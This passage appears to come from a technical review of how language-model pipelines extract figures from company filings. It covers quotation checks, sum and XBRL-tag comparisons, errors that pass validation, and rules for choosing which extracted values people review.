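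Gun and P. J. Liang audited the pipeline in a companion paper, *gTrex*. According to Gun, the editing had changed the stored text of 22.0% of the sampled quotations from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, and 59.5% of those from Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. Most changes only shortened or reformatted the model's own words, but the software had replaced 2.2% of the Gemma quotations and 4.1% of the Qwen ones with other text from the filing.

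The audit also covered ten other models. Of their quotations from management's discussion, 50.6% matched the filing exactly, and 95.6% matched when the software ignored differences in spacing, typography and capital letters. An exact-match rule would therefore reject the 45% of quotations that had the right words but differed slightly in form. A looser rule would accept them, but the software should then store the filing's own text, so that the quotation and its character position agree.

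Substituting a similar sentence is riskier. Suppose a model reads the Halden table and, instead of copying the row, writes "Borrowings under the revolver were $412.5 million at December 31, 2025." The closest sentence in the filing might be identical except for "$380.0" and "2024". Nine of the eleven words match, a similarity of about 0.82, so a rule based on similarity alone would accept last year's sentence as evidence for this year's balance.

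Gun and Liang tested a repair method with safeguards, which block a replacement that changes a number's sign, for example. It replaced 805 quotations. Two outside readers then compared a random 100 of the replacements with the model's words:

| Judgement | Replacements |
|---|---|
| Both readers: meaning kept | 74 |
| Both readers: meaning changed | 7 |
| Both readers: unclear | 2 |
| Readers disagreed | 17 |

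If the sample is typical, about 56 of the 805 replacements changed the meaning, or close to 200 if all the disputed replacements did too. The readers compared quotations with each other, so the result does not measure how many values lost their support. It also does not cover repairs made without safeguards, such as those in Gun's own pipeline, which might do worse. Two language models judged the same 100 replacements and agreed on 86, but both human readers had chosen a different label for six of those 86.

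A reviewer who sees only the replacement cannot tell that the model never cited it, so the database should keep the model's original words, the replacement and the rule that produced it.

### Links lost in merging

Reconciliation can break the link between a value and its source even when every quotation was accurate. If the debt note and management's discussion both give $412.5 million for Halden's revolver and the software deletes one of the two rows, it also deletes that row's quotation, and the database no longer shows that two parts of the filing agree.

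Losing a conflicting row is worse. In the BioLargo example, a reviewer who sees only the final row finds a quotation that supports $1,663 thousand but sees no sign that SLIDERS rejected the balance sheet's figure of $1,740 thousand.

Merging partial records creates a row whose amount comes from one page and whose interest rate comes from another, so one quotation per row is not enough. SLIDERS stores a quotation for each field, which avoids this problem if each quotation stays with its value during the merge. When software replaces "the Company" with "Halden Tools, Inc.", the stored name no longer appears in the quotation, so the entry also needs a link to the page that identifies the company.

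Joshi and colleagues argue that reconciliation in SLIDERS is auditable because the model makes every change in SQL. It is auditable only if the database keeps the original rows, including the rejected ones, and the commands in the order they ran.

### The check of 410 facts

The Stanford group's 99% figure for SLIDERS is 99.03% of 410 facts, or about four errors. The April paper covers the check in one sentence, next to a warning that a wrong quotation can mislead the reconciliation step. It doesn't specify who judged the facts, which documents they came from or what counted as correct. The context suggests that someone compared the values with the quotations stored beside them.

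The check probably did not test whether each value was the right one for its field. In the group's later comparison with a hand-made table, 35 of 100 matched records had the wrong amount, so facts drawn from records like those could hardly be 99% correct by that standard. They could be 99% correct if each value only had to match a quotation. Both BioLargo figures would pass this weaker test, since each is an accurate reading of its own line.

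The 99% for facts is consistent with the 55.2% for answers about the hundred reports, because a check of stored facts doesn't count facts the model failed to extract, duplicate rows, or mistakes in the SQL.

Small error rates also add up when an answer depends on many records. If each of 100 values has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A few errors may not change the answer to some questions, such as which company borrowed the most, but an exact total depends on every value being right.

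### What to store when there is no value

When a filing omits a value, there is no sentence to cite as its source. Halden's filing gives no interest rate for the revolver, so that field is empty. It would look the same if the rate were on a page that the model never read.

Software often skips most of a filing. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) used four models to identify which of 15,600 10-Ks state a numerical limit in a debt covenant. A covenant is a condition that a borrower has to meet, such as a cap on debt relative to earnings. Keyword rules first selected the passages for the models to read. The selected passages made up a median of 12.32% of a document's text, and the rules selected nothing in 739 filings.

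Other models then read a sample of the filings from start to finish. Of the filings where all four original models had recorded no limit, an estimated 5% did state one, or about 1% under a narrower definition. The sample contained 16 such misses. Some of the clauses were outside the selected passages. In other cases the software rejected the quotation or dropped a limit written as a formula, or the prompt had not asked for that kind of clause. None of the 16 was a clause that the models had simply overlooked. A log of the passages read would have revealed only the misses outside the selected passages, so the database also has to keep rejected outputs and the rules in force.

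The reason for an empty field determines what evidence there can be:

| What happened | What to store |
|---|---|
| The filing states that the amount is zero | The value 0, with the quotation |
| The model read the passages and found nothing | An empty value, the list of passages, the model's response to each, and the versions of the prompt and schema |
| The software skipped passages | An empty value, the list of skipped passages, and the rule or relevance decision that excluded them |
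| The model's output failed a check | An empty value, the rejected output and the reason for rejection |

Several of these can apply to one field. SLIDERS's relevance prompt already has the model explain briefly why a page does or doesn't matter, so keeping the reasons for skipping pages would take little extra work.

The distinction between zero and unknown affects results. If one company owes $100 million, another owes $50 million and a third has an empty field, SQL leaves out the third and gives an average of $75 million. If the third company has no debt, the true average is $50 million. When a company has no debt but doesn't say so, the database should mark the zero as inferred and store the passages it was inferred from, perhaps including the balance sheet's list of liabilities.

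Gun recommends never storing a failed extraction as zero, because a failure does not show that the filing contains nothing. But the same paper's measure of financial distress is zero for 343 filings in which the search found no covenant passage. The paper discloses this, but in a database without search records, those zeros would look like zeros from filings a model had read.

How far an empty result can be relied on depends on the subject and the search. For a different question, about economic shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis, Gun had Claude Opus 5.5 reread 40 risk-factor sections in which four models had found no current or past shock. It also found none, but with only 40 sections, the true miss rate could be as high as 9%. To check that the rereading could detect shocks, Gun inserted passages describing them from other filings into 17 of the sections, and the model found all 17.

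## What automatic checks catch and what passes them

Software can test every record before a person looks at any. The tests take little effort to run and remove many bad records, but none proves that a value is correct. A wrong value that passes every test is called a passing error.

### Format, quotation and value

The simplest check compares each field with the schema. An amount has to be a number, a date has to exist and a currency has to be on a fixed list. This stops a model from storing "approximately $400 million" as an amount or 31 June as a balance date. For Halden Tools, the invented company from the earlier sections, the check would miss a model storing the 2024 revolver balance of $380.0 million instead of the 2025 balance of $412.5 million, since both are valid numbers.

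A second check searches the cited page for the stored quotation. It catches quotations that the model made up or took from another page, unless the software altered them before the check. A value from the wrong column still passes, because its quotation appears on the page.

Software can also check that the value appears in the quotation. This catches a misread digit, such as 421.5 for 412.5, and an invented interest rate attached to a real but irrelevant line. Because the database holds 412,500,000 where the quoted line has 412.5, software usually compares the digits and ignores the scale, so a balance wrongly recorded as $412.50 also passes. A wrong value passes too if it appears elsewhere in the same line, as 380.0 does here. The check rejects correct values that the filing never prints, such as a zero inferred from the absence of any debt.

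### The Filing-Evidence test

Krishna Nandula's Filing-Evidence test, described in *Show Your Work*, measured how many errors get past these checks. Nandula took the latest 10-K and 10-Q of 45 large US companies and generated 1,000 questions about single figures. For 875 of them, the model received the page with the answer, a neighbouring page and a random one. For the other 125, it received three pages that did not contain the figure. It had to return the value, its scale, and the page and line it came from, or answer "not found". The answer key came from the companies' Inline XBRL tags.

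An answer passed if it had the required format, cited one of the three pages, quoted that page word for word and gave a value that appeared in the quotation. The software ignored plus and minus signs because companies print negative numbers in different ways.

The ten models each came from a different developer and were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Their error rates are a poor guide to those of frontier models, the most capable ones available.

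With one attempt and no extended reasoning, accuracy ranged from 17.1% for OLMo-3-7B to 82.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. An answer counted as accurate only if its evidence also passed the checks. Pooled over the ten models, accuracy was 79.2% for current figures in the main statements, 46.0% for business segments and 41.4% for numbers in prose.

On the questions that had an answer, the ten models together gave 5,293 correct answers and 944 wrong answers that passed every check. About 15% of the answers that passed were therefore wrong. The share was about 5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 32% for OLMo-3-7B, so the reliability of a passing answer depends heavily on the model. Another 73 answers passed even though the figure was not on the pages.

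Of the 944 passing errors, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit. Another 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were for the wrong item. Fixed rules in the grading code sorted the errors into these groups. Nandula planned to review the sorting by hand but did not. Counting some of the scale errors may be unfair to the models, because for 30 questions the page with the answer did not state units. Without those questions, the share of scale errors falls to 54%.

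One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to 30 September 2025. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate model, quoted the correct line:

> Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145

The model answered −2,874 million, but the right answer was 3,145 million. The four numbers are presumably for the third quarter of 2026 and of 2025, then the first nine months of each year, so the model chose a period of the right length but from the wrong year. The answer passed the checks because its format was valid, its page was one of the three, and its quotation was exact and contained 2,874. A database that relied on these checks would have stored a decrease of $2.9 billion instead of an increase of $3.1 billion.

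Even if a model had to quote the column heading too, it could quote "2025" and still take the number from the 2026 column. As Nandula suggests, software would also have to check that the heading belongs to the number, for example by comparing their positions in the table.

### Why retrying adds passing errors

Nandula also gave the models a second attempt whenever an answer failed a check. The new prompt named the failed check but didn't reveal the answer. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

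Retries could not reduce the number of passing errors, because the software sent back only answers that had failed the check. The number rose for seven of the ten models, and the rise was statistically significant for four of those seven. A model told that its value is not in the quotation can reread the page and correct the value, or it can keep the wrong value and look for a line that contains it. With Microsoft's Phi-4, 16 of 177 retried answers became passing errors.

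Across the ten models, retries added 204 correct answers and 79 wrong answers that passed the checks. About 28% of the answers that passed only on the second attempt were wrong, nearly twice the rate for the first attempt. A database should therefore record which values came from a retry.

Letting a model reason at length before answering worked better. Five of the ten models have a reasoning mode, and using it reduced passing errors for all five, for example from 112 to 56 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It also made the models generate 8 to 67 times as much text. Qwen3.5-9B's passing errors fell from 36 to 16, but its accuracy also fell, to 74.6%, partly because it often reached the length limit before giving an answer.

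### The same errors in frontier models

Frontier models rarely miscopy a number, but they sometimes attach the wrong meaning to it. *NumTrace* scored each number in an agent's answer twice, once for its digits and once for whether it had the right company, concept, period, unit and scope. The digits were right about 99% of the time for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but 6.2% of Claude's numbers and 5.3% of GPT's had the right digits and the wrong meaning.

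Most of these errors involved Form 13F, on which investment managers list their shareholdings. The form's instructions changed the unit from thousands of dollars to dollars in January 2023, so a reader has to know the filing date to interpret a value. On ordinary financial statements, the rates were only 1.8% and 0.7%, but the errors were of familiar kinds. For example, Claude read a column of a JPMorgan pay table as thousands of dollars when it was in dollars, turning $542 into $0.54 million.

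These rates come from an automatic scorer. A financial analyst who reviewed a sample found that the scorer had accepted some wrong numbers and rejected some correct ones. Across the three agents tested, the analyst put the share of numbers with the right meaning at 88.0%, compared with the scorer's 90.6%.

### Adding up the parts

Many tables in filings include a total, and software can check that the stored parts add up to it. Suppose Halden's debt table has three lines and a total. The table below shows the correct records for 2025 and the records after each of three mistakes, all in dollars.

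| Line | Correct | One digit misread | "Millions" read as "thousands" | 2024 column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolver | 412,500,000 | 472,500,000 | 412,500 | 380,000,000 |
| Term loan | 250,000,000 | 250,000,000 | 250,000 | 275,000,000 |
| Senior notes | 300,000,000 | 300,000,000 | 300,000 | 300,000,000 |
| Sum of the lines | 962,500,000 | 1,022,500,000 | 962,500 | 955,000,000 |
| Stored total | 962,500,000 | 962,500,000 | 962,500 | 955,000,000 |
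| Result | Passes | Fails by 60,000,000 | Passes | Passes |

Checking that the line items add up to the total catches a misread digit. It misses a scale error that divides every number in the column by 1,000, including the total, because scaling all the numbers by the same factor preserves the sum. It also misses figures taken from last year's column by mistake, because last year's line items add up to last year's total.

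A sum can also reveal an omission, which quotation checks never do. If the senior notes were missing, the lines would add up to $300 million less than the total. But the check would not reveal that Halden's $15 million subsidiary loan is missing, because that loan is in a sentence outside the table. It would also miss a swap of the revolver and the term loan. Software also has to allow for rounding, so a small error in the last digit can pass. If each of the four printed figures is rounded to the nearest $0.1 million, the lines and the total can differ by up to $0.2 million without any mistake.

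Government accounts suit this method because they have totals at many levels. Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract seven volumes of the 2020–21 finances of the Indian state of Karnataka, just over a thousand pages. They had no correct version to compare with, so they relied on checks within the documents:

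| Check | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed items add up to the total above them | 1,304 of 1,634 | 80% |
| The same total agrees in two different tables | 648 of 677 | 96% |
| All checks | 1,952 of 2,311 | 84% |

Another test was whether the headings extracted from different tables formed the same hierarchy. They did in 74% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the volume.

These percentages measure consistency, not accuracy. A single misread number can make a whole group fail, so far more than 84% of the values may be right. But errors that leave the sums intact would go undetected, so values in a group that passes may still be wrong. A failed check also helps reviewers locate errors. One report flagged page 3 of the first volume, where the sums held for two of the four columns of figures and failed for the other two, so a reviewer can go straight to the columns that failed.

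Company accounts have fewer such totals and more relationships that hold only approximately. For *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) made 1,942 faulty versions of the statements of 43 large US companies by changing one number at a time. A program that checks 15 accounting relationships, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity, caught 52.8% of the errors. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of arithmetic errors within a statement. At the strictest setting, the size of an error hardly mattered, because the program caught almost any change to a relationship it checked and missed the rest. It raised no false alarms on the 43 correct sets of statements, though Panda had prepared those so that the relationships held exactly.

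When Panda doubled the number of relationships to 30, the program caught every error and also flagged every correct set of statements. Some of the new rules used an incomplete list as if it were complete, for example by equating capital expenditure with all the cash a company invests.

Language models made the same mistake when Panda asked them to work through a checklist, and nine of fourteen flagged errors in at least 95% of the correct statements. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The simplified statements had left out the items that made up the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms and caught 79% of the errors after Panda rounded the altered numbers as a company would. The checklist may have encouraged false alarms, and stronger models are now available, but a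 sum is still useful as a check only if the software can identify which lines belong to the total.

### Comparing with the previous period

A comparison with last year can catch the scale error that the sum check missed. If the database has $380 million for Halden's revolver in 2024 and a new record has $412,500 for 2025, the balance seems to have fallen by 99.9%. Software can flag any change above, say, 50%. That rule would also flag the $1.0 billion credit limit stored as the balance, because the balance would seem to have risen by 163%.

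A value taken from the wrong column is harder to catch. The true change is a rise of 8.6%, but a record that repeats last year's $380 million shows no change, so the wrong value looks more normal than the right one. Software could flag exact repeats, but many balances, such as Halden's senior notes, do stay the same. A mistake that the model makes every year also passes. If the model stored the credit limit for both 2024 and 2025, the two records would agree.

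Real changes cause false alarms, since a company can repay a loan or double its debt to buy a competitor. A stricter version of the check compares the same year's balance across two filings. Halden's 10-K for 2025 repeats the 2024 balance, so software can compare it with the balance it extracted from the previous year's filing. A mismatch means that one of the extractions is wrong or that the company has restated the figure. In Panda's test, the fixed rules caught only 14% of errors in year-to-year relationships, the lowest rate for any type of error.

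### Comparing with the company's own tags

An Inline XBRL tag gives a figure's concept, period, unit and full value, which a quotation does not. If Halden tagged its revolver balance as 412,500,000 dollars at 31 December 2025, comparing the extracted figure with the tag exposes both the scale error and the wrong column. The same comparison would have exposed all 944 passing errors in Filing-Evidence, since Nandula identified them by comparing the answers with tags.

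But the figures that most need a language model are the untagged ones, and for those there is nothing to compare with.

The software also has to choose the right tag. In one error from *NumTrace*, Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's current debt as $4,892 million, which was the long-term debt due within a year. The correct figure was $4,955 million. The two figures have different tags, and a program that picked the wrong tag would mark the error as correct.

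Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, describe a program that combines tags with other checks. It starts with a question, an answer and a fixed set of evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, works out what the question asks for and lists the numbers behind the answer, with a quotation, period, unit and company for each. Software discards any quotation that is not in the evidence or doesn't contain its number. Fixed rules then decide which of five tests apply:

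- whether the source was already public on the date the question assumes;
- whether the numbers are in the source and match the filed tags;
- whether numbers used together have compatible periods, units and companies;
- whether the arithmetic is right and agrees with the calculation rules in the filing;
- whether the formula fits the measure that the question asks for.

The program accepts an answer only if it passes every test that applies, and rejects it if a test proves it wrong. If evidence is missing, the program neither accepts nor rejects the answer.

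In one case, the model gave Texas Instruments' total current assets as $8,946 million, the sum of four amounts it found in the filing (3,225, 1,656, 1,963 and 2,102). The quotations, dates, units and arithmetic all passed. But the company's tagged data list five components of the total, and the model left out the fifth, inventory of $4,804 million. The correct total was $13,750 million, so the program rejected the answer.

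Guan and colleagues tested the program on five sets of answers:

| Test | Wrong answers | Rejected | Accepted | No verdict | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 99 | 94 | 1 | 4 | 17 of 501 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 22 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 6 of 45 |
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 190 | 135 | 21 | 34 | 65 of 167 |
| FinQA | 117 | 25 | 49 | 43 | 46 of 483 |
| TAT-QA | 59 | 4 | 43 | 12 | 13 of 541 |

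The best result came from XBRLFiling, a set of 600 questions about subtotals in US filings. *VeriFin* (2026) introduced the set along with an earlier program of this kind. The set is ideal for this method because nearly all of its answers can be recalculated from tagged figures. A language model that judged the same answers without the tags rejected almost as many wrong answers (92) as this method did, but it also rejected 247 right ones.

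In FinQA and TAT-QA, the program had only a passage and a table to check against, much as it would for a record from an untagged footnote. It accepted 43 of the 59 wrong answers in TAT-QA. Acceptance there was very weak evidence of correctness, because 92% of accepted answers were right, compared with 91% without any check.

Guan and colleagues warn that an incomplete checker can give "false assurance" and that "an accepted claim is not an audit opinion". They intend the program to flag problems for a human reviewer, not to approve figures.

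### When the tags are wrong

Companies also make mistakes in their tags. The industry group XBRL US publishes open rules that flag likely errors, such as a negative cost or a total that differs from the sum of its parts. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models on 1,102 cases built from errors flagged by these rules. The best score was 13.86% on the numerical task, in which a model had to find a reported value and calculate what it should have been. When asked to find wrongly chosen tags, the best model named at least one in only about 12% of cases. GPT-4o scored 91.8% when it only had to say which of three kinds of error linked two given items.

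The numerical scores are out of date, and they were low partly because of formatting errors. The model with the best score gave output in the wrong format 71% of the time. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested the numerical task on 1,000 new cases. A rule-based program without a language model got 86.7% right, and a system that added Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 87.7%. On 100 cases chosen for their difficulty, a coding agent scored 83% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% with GPT-6 Astra. Adding the rule-checking tools raised these scores to 91% and 93%.

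The best entries in the FinReason Cup, a 2026 competition with the same task, scored 97.8%. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes an entry that scored 95.3% using only fixed rules and processed all 680 cases of an earlier round in 1.4 seconds.

Arithmetic was not the main obstacle for the competition's two joint winners. One of the three rules flags values with the wrong sign, and in all 110 practice cases the correct answer was the reported value with its sign reversed. Of the winners' 25 combined "calculation errors", at least 23 were on cases of this kind, which required no addition. Beskorovainyi attributes such errors to choosing the wrong fact or method. The remaining errors in Beskorovainyi's own entry were mostly in filings that tag several values for the same item and period, for example for different parts of a company.

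Every case in these numerical tests contained a known error, and the question named the item and the period. The scores don't measure how often a model would find an error without that help, or how often it would flag a correct filing. Neither AuditFlow nor this competition task covers wrongly chosen tags, so neither provides a newer figure to compare with the 12% from 2025.

When an extracted value and a tagged value disagree, either could be wrong. Software should keep both, flag the record, and note any XBRL US rule the tag breaks, instead of overwriting the extracted value.

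## Choosing which records a person reviews

Automatic checks miss some wrong values, and a large database has too many records for people to reread them all, so a review rule selects which ones a person sees. The rule can use the model's stated confidence, disagreement between a fixed program and a model, disagreement between several models, or a separate detector trained to recognise errors.

Suppose a database has 10,000 fields and 500 of them are wrong. A rule flags 1,500 fields for review, including 450 of the errors:

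| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,450 | 8,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The rule catches 90% of the errors. If the reviewers correct every error they see, the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, but 50 errors remain in the 8,500 fields that nobody reads. Of the 1,500 flagged fields, 1,050 were already right, so the reviewers find an error in about every third field they check. In the unflagged fields, they would find one in every 170, so catching the last 50 errors would take far more reviews than catching the first 450.

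### The model's stated confidence

The easiest rule to apply is to have the model give each value a confidence score and have a person review the values with low scores. This works only if wrong values tend to get lower scores than right ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

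Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested two models for the Singapore bank OCBC on invoices and advertising order forms. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74. To keep errors to at most 10% of unreviewed fields, the bank could skip review of only 0.1% to 7.0% of all fields. The models gave high confidence scores to nearly every field. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, mistook a printout's time stamp for the document's issue date and stated a confidence of 0.94.

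*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o on invoices, where the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69. The probabilities that the model assigned to the words it wrote did little better, at 0.71. Asking the model five times and counting how often the answers matched reached 0.74. Repetition doesn't reveal errors that the model makes the same way every time, such as consistently misreading a line, because the answers still agree.

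Word probabilities can work much better after fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the task. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested this. A page skipped full review only if every field had a probability of at least 0.99. Of the 2,702 pages that passed, 19 had an error, and the rule sent 97.2% of the pages with errors to full review. On a second task, which included owners' details, only 0.6% of pages passed, so the same threshold saved almost no work.

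These tests used forms rather than annual reports, and the models were small or old. Frontier models may rate their own answers more accurately. But many errors in data extracted from filings come from using the wrong definition. For example, a model might store the credit limit of Halden Tools, the invented company from the earlier sections, as its loan balance. Because the limit is clearly printed, nothing on the page would lower the model's confidence.

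### Disagreement between a fixed program and a model

A fixed program and a language model make different kinds of mistakes, so a conflict between them could be a better warning of an error. *FinReporting* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to annual reports from the United States, Japan and China. A program first extracts 18 standard items, such as revenue and total assets, from machine-readable tags in the American and Japanese reports and from PDF tables in the Chinese ones.

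A model then compares each value with the filing and chooses one of three actions: keep the value, repair it or send it to a person. It may repair a value only if the program found nothing or could not parse what it found, and the new value must match evidence in the filing. With GPT-4o as the model, the results for ten companies in each country were:

| Country | Fields sent to people | Accuracy |
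|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.6% | 90.2% |
| Japan | 15.6% | 88.4% |
| China | 40.6% | 82.1% |

A simpler pipeline sent 5.6% of the American fields to people and had an accuracy of 89.4%. The more complex system sent more fields to people and was less than one percentage point more accurate. In Japan the two systems had identical scores. In China the simpler pipeline had an accuracy of 78.2% and sent 26.7% of fields to people, while the more complex system was four points more accurate and sent a larger share.

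The choice of model had a large effect on how much people had to review. In a comparison of six models on the American reports, GPT-5.2 sent 8.9% of fields to people and DeepSeek-Chat sent all of them, yet every model's accuracy was between 90.0% and 90.2%. If people had corrected the flagged fields before the scoring, DeepSeek-Chat's accuracy should have been close to 100%, so the scores seem to describe the data before human correction. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were in flagged fields, which is needed to judge the rule.

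The method is less useful for facts in footnotes that companies don't tag.

### Disagreement between models

Several models can read the same text, tagged or not, and people can review the records on which the models disagree. Gun's covenant study tested what this rule misses by having four models determine whether 15,600 annual reports state a numerical limit in a debt covenant. The models were two versions of Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. All four gave the same answer for about 89% of the reports, so people would review the other 11%.

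Disagreement helped identify filings that needed checking. Two other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read a sample of filings in full and found a stated limit in 48 of the 60 disputed ones. Agreement that a limit existed was reliable, since they found one in 138 of 140 such filings, but agreement that there was no limit was less reliable.

Gun demonstrated the problem by changing one rule without changing the models' output. The first rule counted a limit only if it was in the main report. The second also counted limits in debt contracts attached as exhibits. In one filing, an attached contract caps the company's leverage ratio at 4.00 to 1.00, but the main report gives no level. All four models recorded "no" for this filing under the first rule and "yes" under the second.

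Counting exhibits raised the share of filings with a recorded limit by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.30 points. The answers changed in 601 filings, and in 310 of those all four models switched from "no" to "yes". The readers checked 100 of the 310 and found a limit in 98.

A researcher who used only the main reports could overestimate how much disclosure increased. In those reports, the share of companies disclosing a limit appeared to rise by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025. With exhibits included, it rose by less than 8 points, because many of the early limits were in contracts filed as exhibits. The models agreed with each other about as well with or without the exhibits.

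### Why a shared error cancels

Let t be the true amount, s an error that both models make, and e₁ and e₂ the errors that each makes alone. The two outputs are:

a = t + s + e₁

b = t + s + e₂

Subtracting one from the other gives:

a − b = e₁ − e₂

Both t and s have disappeared. The difference measures only the errors that the models do not share.

For Halden's revolver, t is $412.5 million. If the schema uses the vague term "borrowing", both models may store the $1.0 billion limit, which makes s equal to $587.5 million. If neither model makes another mistake, the difference between their values is zero and nobody reviews the record. If the second model also misreads a digit and adds $10 million, a reviewer sees a $10 million difference, but both values are more than $500 million too high.

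Yes-or-no answers work the same way, except that an error flips the answer instead of adding to it. A shared error flips both answers, so they still match. The answers differ only when exactly one model makes an error.

### Where the 16 misses came from

The 16 missed limits mentioned earlier came from 220 filings in which all four models had found none. Eleven were among the 60 filings that had a debt contract attached, and five were among 120 that did not. The readers found none in the 40 filings from which the software had selected no text. The misses had these causes:

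| Cause | Misses |
|---|---|
| The clause was outside the passages that the software selected | 5 |
| The limit was a formula, and the software counted only plain numbers | 2 |
| The prompt did not ask for that kind of clause | 8 |
| The software rejected the quotation | 1 |

The eight clauses that the prompt did not cover included limits on dividends and a requirement to pay a revolving loan down to zero for 30 days each year. The rejected quotation set a minimum interest coverage ratio of 2:1, which all four models had extracted correctly. The sentence ran across a page break, and each model left out the page number and header that interrupted it, so the software couldn't find the quotation in the filing and discarded all four answers.

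After weighting to represent all the filings, these omissions and another 50 from a separate test affect about 3.7% of filings. If people reviewed only the disagreements, about 4% of the unreviewed filings would contain a limit missing from the database. Under Gun's definition, all four models would miss about one in eight filings with a limit.

The estimate depends on the two readers, which are language models and could both miss the same clause. They agreed on 410 of the 420 filings they read, but the algebra above also applies to their agreement. Gun labelled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' answers. Thirty of those clauses already had a settled answer, and Gun's label matched it on 24 and differed on two. Gun left the other four undecided.

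Adding more models to the same pipeline would not have helped much. Gun ran two more, and in 270 of the 310 filings all six switched together. Some shared rules do affect disagreement. One filter dropped limits that a model had tagged as applying to something other than debt, such as a bank's capital requirements. The models often tagged the same clause differently, so removing the filter reduced disagreement by 1.7 to 2.9 points. But the filter still hid errors in 56 filings where all four models had tagged a real debt covenant wrongly.

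A second extraction is a better check if the model reads different text or reads the same text in a different way. Kumar had GPT-4o read each invoice twice, once looking for each field in turn and once listing whatever values stood out. Adding the second reading to an error detector raised its AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928. For long filings, changing which passages the model receives may matter more than changing the prompt, because the model can't extract a clause it never receives.

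### Detectors trained on labelled errors

A detector can be trained on examples of right and wrong extractions to combine several signals. The detector built by Jin and colleagues uses a value's legibility, its position compared with similar documents, its format and a second model's answer. Its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.997. It could accept 49% to 72% of fields without review when the limit on errors among accepted fields was 10%, and 28% to 68% when the limit was 5%. Even a 5% error rate is high for a financial database, and position is a weaker clue in annual reports than in invoices, which tend to reuse the same templates.

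Kumar's detector had an AUROC of 0.928. Kumar writes that when the lowest-scoring 20% of fields were sent to people, the rest were 99.1% accurate. This is impossible as stated, because about 26.6% of all fields were wrong. Even if every reviewed field had been wrong, the remaining 80% could have been at most about 92% accurate. The 99.1% must refer to a smaller group of high-scoring fields.

SCAPE takes its signals from inside the model. It is the error detector in ReDD, a system from the University of Toronto that Chao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Deep Dive*, describe. Like SLIDERS, ReDD turns documents into tables for a question. While its model writes a value, each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and SCAPE uses them to predict whether the value is wrong. It works in five steps:

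1. **Collect the states.** For each value, SCAPE takes the hidden states at each layer and computes their average and maximum over the words or pieces of words in the value.
2. **Train the classifiers.** People, or several stronger models, label 50 extracted values as right or wrong. SCAPE trains a small classifier for each layer, which gives the probability that a value is wrong.
3. **Score both labels.** SCAPE calculates how badly the probabilities fit the label "right" and how badly they fit "wrong". If one layer gives a 0.9 probability of error, the misfit is 0.9 for "right" and 0.1 for "wrong". The scores from all the layers form a point in a space with one dimension per layer.
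4. **Calibrate.** SCAPE uses part of a second set of 150 labelled values to divide this space into cells. It uses the rest to rank the cells by how often points for the correct label fall there rather than points for the incorrect one. It then keeps the best cells until they contain the correct-label points of a chosen share of the examples, 1 − α.
5. **Decide.** For a new value, SCAPE checks which labels fall in the cells it kept. It accepts the value if only "right" does. If "wrong" does, a person reviews the value, even if "right" also fits.

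The threshold is α. A smaller α keeps more cells, so "wrong" remains possible for more values and people review more of them. A variant, SCAPE-Hyb, adds another dimension that measures how much the layers disagree.

With α at 0.15, SCAPE-Hyb had these results on five sets of documents. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and false-alarm rates, assuming that reviewers fix every error they see.

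| Documents | Wrong or missing before | After | Flagged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 6.2% | 1.0% | 9% | 84% |
| Bird | 8.3% | 1.2% | 12% | 86% |
| Galois | 7.4% | 1.2% | 11% | 84% |
| FDA device filings | 9.2% | 1.7% | 12% | 82% |
| Legal contracts | 18.7% | 2.1% | 22% | 89% |

Chao and colleagues write in their abstract that errors fall below 1%, but the error rate in their results table is slightly higher. For the contracts, part of the gain may come from a step that merges pieces of a long document.

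On Spider, SCAPE-Hyb left 1.0% of values wrong. On the same extractions, a simpler rule based on the model's stated confidence left 4.4% wrong, and one based on agreement between repeated answers left 5.3%. Both simpler rules also raised slightly more false alarms. This is the most direct evidence that a trained detector can leave fewer errors than stated confidence for a similar amount of review work.

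Getting close to zero errors requires reviewing much more of the data. On Spider, reviewing 4.9% of the data left 5.3% of values wrong, reviewing 9.2% left 2.5%, and reviewing 31% left 0.2%. These shares probably count rows rather than single values. The average query had 1,733 rows, and 31% of that is 537, fewer than the 608 unnecessary reviews reported at that setting.

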